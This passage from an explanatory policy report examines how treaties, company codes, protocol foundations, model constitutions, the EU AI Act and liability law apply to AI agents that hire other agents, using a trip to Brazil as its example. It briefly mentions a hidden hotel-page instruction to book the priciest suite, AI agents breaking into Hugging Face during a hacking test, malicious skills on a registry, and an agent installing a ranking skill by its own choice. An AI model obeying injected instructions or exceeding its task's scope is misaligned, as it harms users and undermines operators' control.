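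An older precedent comes from banking, where US supervisors issued guidance in 2011 on the risks of the mathematical models that banks use. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues credit it with giving banks and supervisors a shared vocabulary and set of controls, which let them assess model risk and compare it across institutions. New guidance replaced it in April 2026. The precedent is encouraging, but unlike OWASP, the agencies that issued the guidance already supervised the institutions it was written for.

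OWASP's list is spreading in other ways. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of an AI governance framework for the financial industry, links to its categories. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who have an interest in presenting the project as a success, have announced a programme to recognise and certify organisations that put the Top 10 into practice. They also report that Amazon and Microsoft refer to OWASP's earlier work on agent threats or build it into their products. A reference in a product manual is not binding, but wide adoption could matter in court, because a company that ignores what most of its competitors do has a harder time showing that it took reasonable care.

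To help the traveller, the taxonomy would also have to be specific enough for a judge to apply. A judge who reads that companies should guard against cascading failures or miscoordination still doesn't know whether the start-up should have split the budget, kept a running total or asked the traveller before the second order. AP2's rule that an agent may not use one budget twice is much narrower, but a court could tell whether someone had broken it.

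## Whom do charters and conventions bind?

A court could apply AP2's rule against using one budget twice only to a company that had agreed to follow AP2. Charters, which state an ecosystem's values or duties, likewise apply only to parties that have agreed to them. Many promise privacy, fairness or human oversight in similar words, but they bind different parties, and the operator of a hired agent may not be bound by any of them.

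| Whom the charter binds | Example | What makes it binding | Whom it could reach on the trip to Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI | Ratification | Germany, through the EU |
| Companies | The Hiroshima Process code of conduct | A company's own public promise | The US model company, if it takes part |
| Participants in a protocol or platform | A foundation's charter or a website's terms of use | Joining the project or opening an account | Operators with an account on the platform |
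| Agents | A developer's constitution or model specification | Training | Agents that run on that developer's models |

### A treaty between states

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Each party must take measures to ensure that AI systems respect human dignity, equality, privacy and democratic processes, and that somebody is accountable for the harm these systems do. Governments must also provide for risk assessments throughout a system's life and consider banning uses incompatible with human rights. The treaty leaves most of the detail to each country.

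The treaty requires countries to provide an accessible and effective remedy when an AI system violates someone's human rights, but only where their international obligations already require one. People must be able to complain to an authority and, if the system could significantly affect human rights, must get enough information to contest a decision. These provisions could help a traveller whose agent leaked a medical condition, but an agent that overspent by 300 euros is unlikely to have violated the traveller's human rights. The treaty creates no court. Each country appoints an independent body to oversee compliance at home and reports to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations.

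Most agents belong to private companies, which the treaty reaches only indirectly. A government must address the risks from companies' AI systems, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the principles, which the EU will apply through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart, since the treaty's official explanatory report allows a government to rely even on voluntary measures.

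Stoyanova shows that earlier drafts applied to companies as well as governments and gave individuals specific rights, such as having a human review a decision. The draft of July 2023 dropped the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights. A study before the negotiations had described a loose framework as one option and listed among its advantages that states would be more willing to commit to it.

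The Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states, so the EU's does not count towards those three. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

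Of the four countries involved in the trip, Germany would come under the treaty through the EU. The United States has signed but not ratified, and Singapore and Brazil have not signed. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has instead published voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Promises by companies

Companies cannot join the treaty, although Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement on human rights with the Council of Europe (2026). They can instead make their own public promises. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as part of its Hiroshima Process. The code encourages 11 actions, including identifying risks and reporting publicly, according to Brookings. The OECD runs a scheme in which companies describe how they follow the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima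 AI Reporting Framework*.

Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that those reports were uneven, partly because the form had little structure. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Anthropic answered several questions about risk by referring readers to its website. An outsider would struggle to use answers this different to compare how two companies supervise their agents, although a short report can still be good.

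In May, the OECD (2026) launched a more structured version of the form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, partly to keep up with agents. It now covers agents as a separate risk. A company can tick a box to say it assesses risks from interactions among several agents. If it does, a follow-up question covers how it monitors its own agents' dealings with other agents, the most important question for the trip. A company that leaves the box empty doesn't have to explain why.

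Between 2 October and 19 November 2026, the OECD published 35 reports, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Salesforce. The OECD does not review or verify the reports, and taking part does not certify that a company follows the code. A company that lies in its report might face action under consumer protection law, so the promises may have some legal force. However, reporting is voluntary, and the list does not include OpenClaw's foundation or anyone who runs an agent at home.

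### Who controls the protocols

Competing companies often give a shared protocol to a foundation so that no single company can change it to suit itself. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block in December 2025. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation six months earlier.

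Member companies fund the Agentic AI Foundation, and those that pay the highest fees get seats on its governing board. The board votes on the budget and on which projects to accept, but MCP's maintainers, the engineers who look after the specification, decide what goes into it. A2A began with a technical steering committee of eight large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. At the IETF, people participate as individuals and hold no formal votes. The chair of a working group judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus". Employers usually pay for the time participants spend, so large companies still have an advantage.

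Charters and conventions mostly govern the code and the people who write it. A foundation can reject a change to the protocol or expel a contributor who harasses others. It generally can't expel an operator whose agents overspend, because the operator doesn't need to be a member to use the protocol, and the open-source licence lets anyone run the software. A foundation could bar that operator from using the protocol's name or logo, but few travellers would notice.

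OpenClaw has the same gap. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and announced that the project would move to a foundation, which OpenAI promised to support. Sponsors can sustain such a project without gaining any say over its users. Ruan examined the ecosystem that spring and found well-developed technical infrastructure but no shared statement of values behind it. The foundation may have adopted one since, but users would not have to accept it to keep their agents running.

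Platforms are in a stronger position because they can refuse service. Meta can close an account on Moltbook, and ClawHub can remove a skill. A platform's terms of use can therefore govern conduct, at least on that platform. Ruan reports that one attack put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, so a rule against such skills would have applied to many cases. However, an operator who loses access to one platform can usually take the same agent to another.

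### Constitutions for models

A constitution, or model specification, describes how a developer's models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, praises Anthropic's transparency in publishing both its specifications and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

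The text affects behaviour mainly through training. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer gives a model written principles, such as respecting people's privacy. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developer rewards similar answers in further training. After this training, the model tends to follow the principles even without being shown the text.

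OpenAI's specification also ranks instructions, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text the model finds on a web page has no authority by default. A model that had learned this ranking perfectly would ignore the hotel's hidden instruction to book the most expensive suite and keep looking for a cheaper room.

No model learns its specification perfectly. OpenAI had published its specification more than two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a hacking test, so their behavior is poor evidence of how agents act in ordinary use. Still, the case shows that publishing a rule does not guarantee that agents will follow it. AP2's conditions are more dependable where they apply, but a constitution can cover situations that nobody thought to write code for.

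A developer's constitution covers only its own models, because those are the only models whose training the developer controls. On the trip, the start-up's agent might run on a model trained to protect medical details, while the transport agent runs on one from a company with different priorities. Another developer could adopt the same constitution, but nobody can force it to. If a model's weights are public, an operator with enough skill can retrain it to ignore the original principles. OpenClaw users don't need that skill, because they can switch to another model.

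The developer can also rewrite its own rules. The Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause development that it recently weakened in a separate safety policy. A developer can revise a constitution in the same way, but publishing it at least lets outsiders see the change and object.

### How privacy gets lost on the way to an agent

Suppose the traveller has a heart condition and wants an aisle seat. The airline needs to know about the seat but not the condition. The Framework Convention requires its parties to protect personal data, but EU law already did so in Germany before the treaty existed. EU law lets a company use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and gives health data extra protection, so a traveller in Germany loses no protection at this stage. In a country with weaker law, a government that had joined the treaty could leave much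 of this protection to voluntary measures.

The start-up then has to turn the law into a company policy. It might promise to share personal details with partners "as needed to arrange your trip", which does not settle whether a partner's agent needs the diagnosis or only the seat preference. The Hiroshima form might not expose the problem, because its checklist of privacy measures, such as encryption and controls over how long companies keep data, doesn't include limits on what one agent may tell another.

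The next loss can occur when the start-up's engineers choose the agent's permissions. To find free dates, the agent needs only the times when the traveller is busy. If the engineers request permission to read the whole calendar, the agent also sees an appointment with a cardiologist. Since the OAuth token states no purpose, the calendar service cannot detect that the agent has more access than it needs. Some calendar services offer a narrower permission that reveals only free and busy times. The engineers could choose it to hide what the appointment is for, without relying on the agent to keep it private.

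Finally, the agent writes to the transport agent. If the traveller has mentioned the heart condition in conversation, the agent might pass it on to explain why the seat matters. The narrowing rule does not prevent this, because it restricts what the transport agent may do, not what the first agent may tell it. Revoking a token also does not delete a message that another operator has already stored. Privacy then depends on the model's training, or on a filter that the start-up applies to outgoing messages.

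In this example, the most serious losses come at the last two steps, after governments and managers have finished their work. A stronger treaty would do little about them unless a law or contract also required engineers to choose the narrowest permission available. The earlier steps would matter much more for a traveller in a country with no useful privacy law.

### Do shared values have to come first?

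Ruan argues that an agent ecosystem needs shared values before its other rules can work. Drawing on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, Ruan compares values to the temperature setting on a thermostat, which uses hardly any energy but controls a furnace that uses a lot. In the same way, human values should limit an ecosystem's rules, and those rules should limit what agents buy and sell. Ruan also looked at dozens of teams building protocols and payment tools for agents and found the same lack of shared values as in OpenClaw. Ruan concluded that markets do not supply these values on their own.

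But if dozens of teams have built working protocols without agreeing on values, perhaps the protocols don't need that agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when people accept a rule for different reasons, or without settling the reasons. The 1,000-euro limit could work like this. The parties can enforce it without discussing human dignity, because the traveller wants to save money, the booking service wants to avoid disputes, and the card issuer wants to reduce fraud.

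The Framework Convention mildly supports this second view. Its negotiators loosened the text, and governments from Uruguay to Japan signed it. But only the EU has ratified it, so even a loose agreement on values has been slow to become law. Payment standards have spread much faster, although companies also stood to profit from them.

Thin agreement works less well where people disagree about what counts as harm. Two operators can both promise to protect privacy even if only one considers a traveller's search history private and the other considers it something to sell. A protocol can include a label such as "private", but the operators still have to agree on what the label forbids. Ruan's argument is more convincing here, though it leaves open whose values should prevail when countries differ. Ruan also concedes that deceptive agents will try to get around the rules whatever values the rules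 are based on, so an ecosystem that starts from values still needs enforcement.

Waiting for shared values would probably delay useful rules on spending limits, identity checks and audit records, with little benefit. The case for shared values is strongest when a rule suits everyone who negotiates it but harms someone else. For example, fifty lenders could agree on a protocol under which all their agents reject the same applicants, who had no part in the negotiations. A law against discrimination could protect those applicants even if the lenders never shared the value behind it.

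## Who is the provider and who is the deployer when agents hire other agents?

A law against discrimination can protect the rejected applicants only if an authority can tell which company has to obey it. The EU's AI Act places most duties on providers and deployers. That division suits a product that one company makes and another uses. But the trip to Brazil involves a model company, a start-up, two more operators, a booking service and a traveller, some of whom have never dealt with each other.

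### Two roles and a rule for switching

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

Who counts as an agent's deployer depends largely on the word "authority". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain it as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. A deployer does not need technical control, as long as it decides what the system is for and how to use it. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it has no say in whether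 or how the agency uses AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or another third party becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it, or turns it to a high-risk use, according to the summary in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The rule concerns only high-risk systems, mainly those for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending, and safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that books holidays would normally be neither. But the Commission applies a similar idea more widely, so a company that retrains another provider's generative system and puts the result into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system.

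In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the rules for such a switch. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must give its successor the technical documentation, describe known failure modes and allow access for testing. It avoids these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Authorities will be able to fine companies that fail to cooperate.

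### Separate duties for models

Companies that develop general-purpose models have their own duties under the AI Act. They must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, they must also evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in deciding whether it belongs in this class.

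A start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model does not normally take over these duties. For this reason, *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from AAIF, the foundation that looks after MCP, distinguishes between the model provider, the agent provider and the deployer. The start-up could become a model provider by retraining the model heavily. In 2025 the Commission suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training.

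The 2026 amendments also postponed much of the Act:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including for agents that deal with people |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
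| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for safety components of regulated products |

Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so its rule for switching roles does not apply yet. Neither does the requirement to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. On 2 August, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the parts that do apply, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

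### The Commission's guidance on agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and forms an AI system together with its interface. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

The European Commission's transparency guidelines are more specific. The Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and the guidelines add that an agent must also disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. If the room agent writes to a hotel receptionist, it would have to disclose both. When the start-up's agent hires the room agent, neither has to disclose anything, because the duty does not cover calls between machines that are not meant to reach a person. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will meet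 people should design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

An agent should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, including when it relies on the output of other AI systems. This might have alerted the traveller that other agents were involved, though not that they shared a budget. The duty to name a principal raises more privacy concerns. A traveller who uses an agent because of a disability may not want every receptionist to know, and it is unclear whether naming the start-up would satisfy the duty.

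### The trip, party by party

The table assumes that the Act reaches everyone involved, although that depends on its rules for companies outside the EU.

| Party | Likely role | Main duty today |
|---|---|---|
| US model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for authorities and for the start-up |
| Singapore start-up | Provider of the travel agent, and perhaps its deployer | Design the agent to disclose that it is AI |
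| Traveller | Neither | None |
| Operators of the hired agents | Providers if they built their agents, deployers if they use someone else's | The same as the start-up's, if they are providers |
| Booking service in Brazil | Neither, unless it uses AI itself | None, or the duties that come with its own system |

Whether the traveller is a deployer depends on the reason for the trip. A freelance photographer flying to Brazil for a job would be a deployer, because she would be acting professionally. This would change little in practice, because the transparency duties for deployers cover things like deepfakes and emotion recognition.

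It is less clear who deploys the room agent. The start-up resembles the company that orders an advertisement, since it wants a room and leaves the method to someone else, which would make the room agent's operator the only deployer. However, the start-up's agent chose the task and set the budget, and the Commission expressly extends its idea of authority to "decentralised workflows". The comparison seems right if the operator decides how the room agent works. If the start-up also writes the agent's instructions and picks its tools, it looks more like a deployer. In either case, people at the start-up decided to let its software hire other agents, but none of them chose this particular one.

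Classifying everyone correctly would not get the traveller's 300 euros back. No duty in the table requires the start-up to divide a budget, and the Act does not determine who compensates whom.

### A hobbyist with open-source software

Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent at home to plan family holidays has none of a deployer's duties, because the use is personal. If they regularly earn money by letting the agent take jobs from strangers, the European Commission would consider the activity professional and the exemption would end.

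The provider is harder to identify. OpenClaw needs the user to supply a language model, so its developers could argue that they publish a component rather than a complete AI system. Under the guidelines, developers of free, open-source components have no transparency duties. If OpenClaw counts as a complete system, its developers have these duties despite the open-source licence.

If it is only a component, the hobbyist who connected it to a model may have created the system and put it into service. The exemption for personal use covers deployers but not providers, so on a literal reading the hobbyist would have a provider's duties. Authorities are unlikely to pursue someone over a holiday assistant, but a user who wants to know the rules still has no clear answer. This situation is not rare. Ruan cites more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet in 82 countries,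 although some probably belong to companies.

Other laws still apply. A hobbyist who carelessly lets an agent damage someone else's files may have to pay for the damage, whatever their role under the AI Act.

### An agent that installs a skill by itself

Suppose a recruitment firm uses an agent to schedule interviews. The agent works out that it could save time by inviting only the best applicants, so it installs a free skill for ranking them. Scheduling is probably an ordinary use, but ranking job applicants is a high-risk one. From December 2027, whoever gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, but in this case no person decided to do so.

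The agent's developer may have ruled out high-risk uses, in which case it does not have to hand over documentation. The skill's author released it under a free, open-source licence. Article 25 requires suppliers to high-risk systems to sign a written agreement about information and technical access, but it exempts free, open-source tools. The recruitment firm, which allowed the agent to install skills and benefits from the ranking, could therefore unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system, with no documentation or contract.

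The firm might reply that the developer designed the agent to extend itself. This matters because a change to a high-risk system is "substantial" only if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines this distinction and concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

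Nobody can draw up such an inventory for an agent that can install any of more than 10,000 skills from a public registry. A firm in a sensitive field can avoid the problem by limiting its agent to skills the firm has checked. The firm would lose some convenience, but it would know when its legal role was about to change.

### An agent assembled at run time

A lender's agent receives a loan application and hires services from three companies. One summarises bank statements, another estimates how secure the applicant's job is, and the third combines the results into a recommendation. Each company sells a general tool, and the combination exists for only a few seconds, but together the tools assess the applicant's creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use.

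The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address such combinations and, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The lender would then probably be both provider and deployer, because it put the combination into service for its own business. This is consistent with Hacker and Holweg's argument in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight must shift towards the orchestration layer, where software coordinates several agents and systems.

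The lender would also need a written agreement with each supplier. Three companies cannot negotiate one in the seconds it takes to process an application, but a registry could require every service to accept standard terms before listing it, and services that refused would be unavailable for loans. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. For lending, simplifying the chain to fit the law may be reasonable. The same restriction would be excessive for an agent that plans a holiday using a weather forecast and a bus timetable, and the Act doesn't impose it there.

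### Singapore's alternative

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, puts less weight on legal labels. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It covers the whole value chain, from model developers and tool suppliers to the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who use it. Under the framework, the deploying organisation remains accountable for what the agent does, and should divide responsibilities among its own staff and use contracts to set out what its outside suppliers must do.

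Under this approach, the start-up would name someone responsible for spending limits and agree with the other operators on who monitors their total spending. That addresses the cause of the overspending far more directly than deciding who is a provider. The approach would also work for the skill the agent installed itself, because the recruitment firm would be responsible for what it let its agent install, whether or not the skill changed the agent's legal category.

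The framework is voluntary, so the start-up could ignore it without being fined. It also relies heavily on contracts, and the traveller is not a party to the contracts between operators. A hobbyist has no staff to divide responsibilities among.

### Contracts that agents make

Contract law determines whether the traveller has to pay for the second booking. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Courts tend to treat its messages as coming from the person or company that uses it. In a 2012 dispute over a flight, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the meaning of an order placed through a computer system depends on how a person would understand it, not on how the computer processed it. Hacker and Holweg also analyse agents' actions within established EU contract law.

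The law on human agents suggests who might bear the loss. If an assistant with a limit of 1,000 euros spends 1,300, the employer may still have to honour the orders if the seller had good reason to believe the assistant was authorised to place them. The booking service saw two permissions for 1,000 euros, both in the traveller's name. If it could reasonably accept both, the traveller would owe 1,300 euros and could try to recover 300 from the start-up, which copied the limit. But both orders reached the same service, so a court might decide that the service should have added them up.

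EU travel law could offer a shorter route, because a claim under the Package Travel Directive of 2015 would not depend on who was a provider or a deployer. Under the directive, a trader that agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors made during the booking process. A start-up that combines a flight and a room for one trip may well be selling a package.

Courts have also rejected attempts to treat software as separately responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this decision together with *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software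 had acted as an employer's agent.

### Defective software and the excuse of autonomy

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

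This may help with agents that change after sale. Blycha and colleagues note that a court assessing whether a product is defective has to consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. A developer whose agent installs a dangerous skill would therefore find it harder to argue that the agent was safe when it was sold.

However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and purely financial loss is not among them:

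| What the agent did | Could the traveller claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Overspent by 300 euros | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deleted the traveller's family photos | Yes, if a defect caused the loss of data |
| Revealed the traveller's heart condition | Not for the breach of privacy alone |
| Ordered the wrong medicine, which made the traveller ill | Yes, if a defect caused the illness |

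The directive also does not cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributes code to OpenClaw would not be liable as a manufacturer, but a company that builds the code into a product it sells could be.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. If the start-up were sued in California, it could not defend itself by saying that its agent copied the limit autonomously, but the traveller would still need a legal basis for the claim, because the law does not make anyone automatically liable.

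### Is there a liability gap?

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), an April review of standards and gaps for AI agents, states that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. It correctly notes that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds the authority it was given. The EU also considered a separate directive on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

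The claim is probably correct if a liability framework has to be a law written specifically for agents, but it would be misleading as a description of what courts can do. Contract, negligence, consumer and product liability law all apply to the people and companies behind an agent, and Air Canada had to pay without any special law on chatbots. California is testing how far existing law reaches AI developers. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the company endangered the public by developing and testing its models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

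Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap": existing protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose registering every agent, tying it to a legal person and checking its actions against legal rules as it acts. This would help an investigator who cannot find the company behind an agent. But not knowing who owns an agent is mostly a problem of evidence, since an owner can be just as liable for an unregistered agent as for a registered one.

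Their own discussion of foreseeability also weakens the idea that agents fall outside the law. A court usually asks whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. After many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, a company cannot easily claim to be surprised by such behaviour, because it accepted the agents' unpredictability as part of the risk.

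Some harms may still occur without any party being careless. If several hotels' pricing agents learn independently to keep prices high, a guest may be unable to show that any hotel was at fault. Strict liability, which makes a party pay regardless of fault, would cover more of these cases. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability an open legal question, and warn that without better infrastructure for tracing agents' actions, companies would have no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it.

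The traveller's main obstacles are that the claim may be hard to prove and the start-up may be unable to pay. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of proving that the start-up copied the limit, and a 50 percent chance that it can pay. Ignoring legal costs, the 300-euro claim is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 300 = 90 euros on average. An audit trail that raised the chance of proof to 90 percent would increase this to 135 euros. If insurance also guaranteed payment, the claim would be worth 270 euros.

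A new law that only declared the start-up liable would not change either chance. The directive that the Commission withdrew might have improved the first, because it would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. But a holiday agent is not high-risk, so this traveller would still have had to prove much of what happened.

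## What happens when an agent's actions cross borders?

The estimate that the traveller's claim is worth 90 euros did not account for the start-up being in Singapore. If the chance of collecting on a German judgment there were one in five, the claim would be worth 18 euros, less than the cost of translating the court papers.

### Whose law and which court?

No single country's law governs the whole trip. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, consumers keep the protection of their home country's law if the trader directed its business at that country, even if the trader's terms choose another law. A start-up that advertises in German and shows prices in euros has probably directed its business at Germany, so the traveller could rely on German consumer law. This protection does not cover services supplied entirely outside the consumer's country, such as a stay in a Brazilian hotel, so Brazilian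 law would probably govern a separate contract for the room. The start-up and the operators it hires are businesses and can choose the law for their own contracts. Their agents might accept standard terms that name a fifth country's law.

For harm that doesn't arise from a contract, EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. If the transport agent deleted the photos on the traveller's laptop in Germany, German law would normally apply, no matter where the agent's operator was.

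The traveller can also sue the start-up in a German court, on much the same condition, that the start-up directed its business at Germany, but collecting the money is harder. Without a treaty, Singapore's courts generally enforce a foreign judgment for money only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted the court's authority. A start-up with no office in Germany could ignore the case and lose nothing in Singapore. The traveller could sue in Singapore instead, but few people would do that for 300 euros.

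### Logs in another country

The traveller needs the delegation records of the start-up's agent to prove that it copied the limit. In a civil case, a German court can formally request them from Singapore under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970. Such requests often take months, and a start-up that deletes its records after 30 days will no longer have them. The US model company may still hold some of the agent's messages. US law lets people involved in a foreign court case ask a US federal court to order a company located there to hand over evidence, although they need a US lawyer.

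Criminal investigators have faster ways to get data from abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows agreements that let another country's investigators send orders directly to US service providers in serious cases, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, authorities in one EU country can order many kinds of online service to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. But copying a spending limit carelessly is not a crime, so nobody could use these powers to investigate the trip. A shared format for audit records would make the start-up's logs easier to read but would not speed up their delivery.

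### Conflicting duties

Some conflicts between countries' rules are manageable. Brazil requires commercial online services to keep access logs for six months, which may be longer than EU data protection law allows. If both sets of rules apply to the booking service, it can probably keep a minimal log for six months and delete everything else.

Other conflicts leave a company with no lawful choice. If the transport agent's operator were in Shanghai, China's Data Security Law would forbid it from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. The US Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about a similar French law, that such a ban does not stop a US court from ordering a party to produce evidence. The operator would then have to risk a penalty in one country or the other.

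Kurtz and Krawiecka call the EU, US and Chinese AI frameworks fundamentally incompatible and warn companies of irreconcilable duties. This fairly describes the dispute over evidence, but it exaggerates the conflict for most of what a travel agent does. No country requires an agent to overspend, so a company that followed the strictest spending rule would comply with all the others.

### How the EU, the United States and China reach foreign agents

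| | Main way of reaching an agent operated from abroad | What it could mean for the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Duties for anyone who sells an AI system in the EU or whose system's output is used there | It has a provider's duties if it offers its agent to people in Germany |
| United States | Control over the US models on which many foreign agents run | It could lose its model at short notice |
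| China | Rules for services offered in mainland China, and sanctions for foreign attacks on Chinese networks | Little, unless it has customers in China |

The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place an AI system on the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the EU, which could include the operators of the two hired agents. However, the Act's introductory text refers to output intended for use in the EU, and those operators may not know that the traveller lives in Germany. They took the job from a Singapore company's agent, and the delegation token includes the traveller's name but not their country. If the token included the country, each operator would know which rules to follow, but every agent in the chain would also receive another personal detail.

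The United States has no comparable federal law on agents. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this a licensing system in practice.

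This gives the US government considerable power over foreign agents, although it did not design the system for that purpose. If the start-up had built its agent on one of the withdrawn models, the agent would have stopped working for 19 days unless the start-up switched to another model, and no court would have needed jurisdiction over the start-up. But withdrawing a model stops harmless agents along with harmful ones, and it has no effect on an operator who has already downloaded a model's weights.

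China has gone furthest in writing standards specifically for agents. In June 2026, it issued its first national standard for connecting them, which provides for a unified identity system (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The standard covers the whole process from registering agents and issuing credentials to interacting with other agents and outside services, according to an article on a Russian technology site (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*). Cao describes the standard as a guideline meant to cut costs and encourage businesses to use agents.

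Chinese companies have also made their own promises about agents. In July, Baidu and other companies joined a pact on agents and personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations led by a research institute under China's industry ministry issued a wider convention on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which range from trust systems and user protection to getting more factories to use agents, so the convention is partly industrial policy. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all signed it, so if they adopt an identity format, other companies in China could find it hard to avoid, even if no law requires it.

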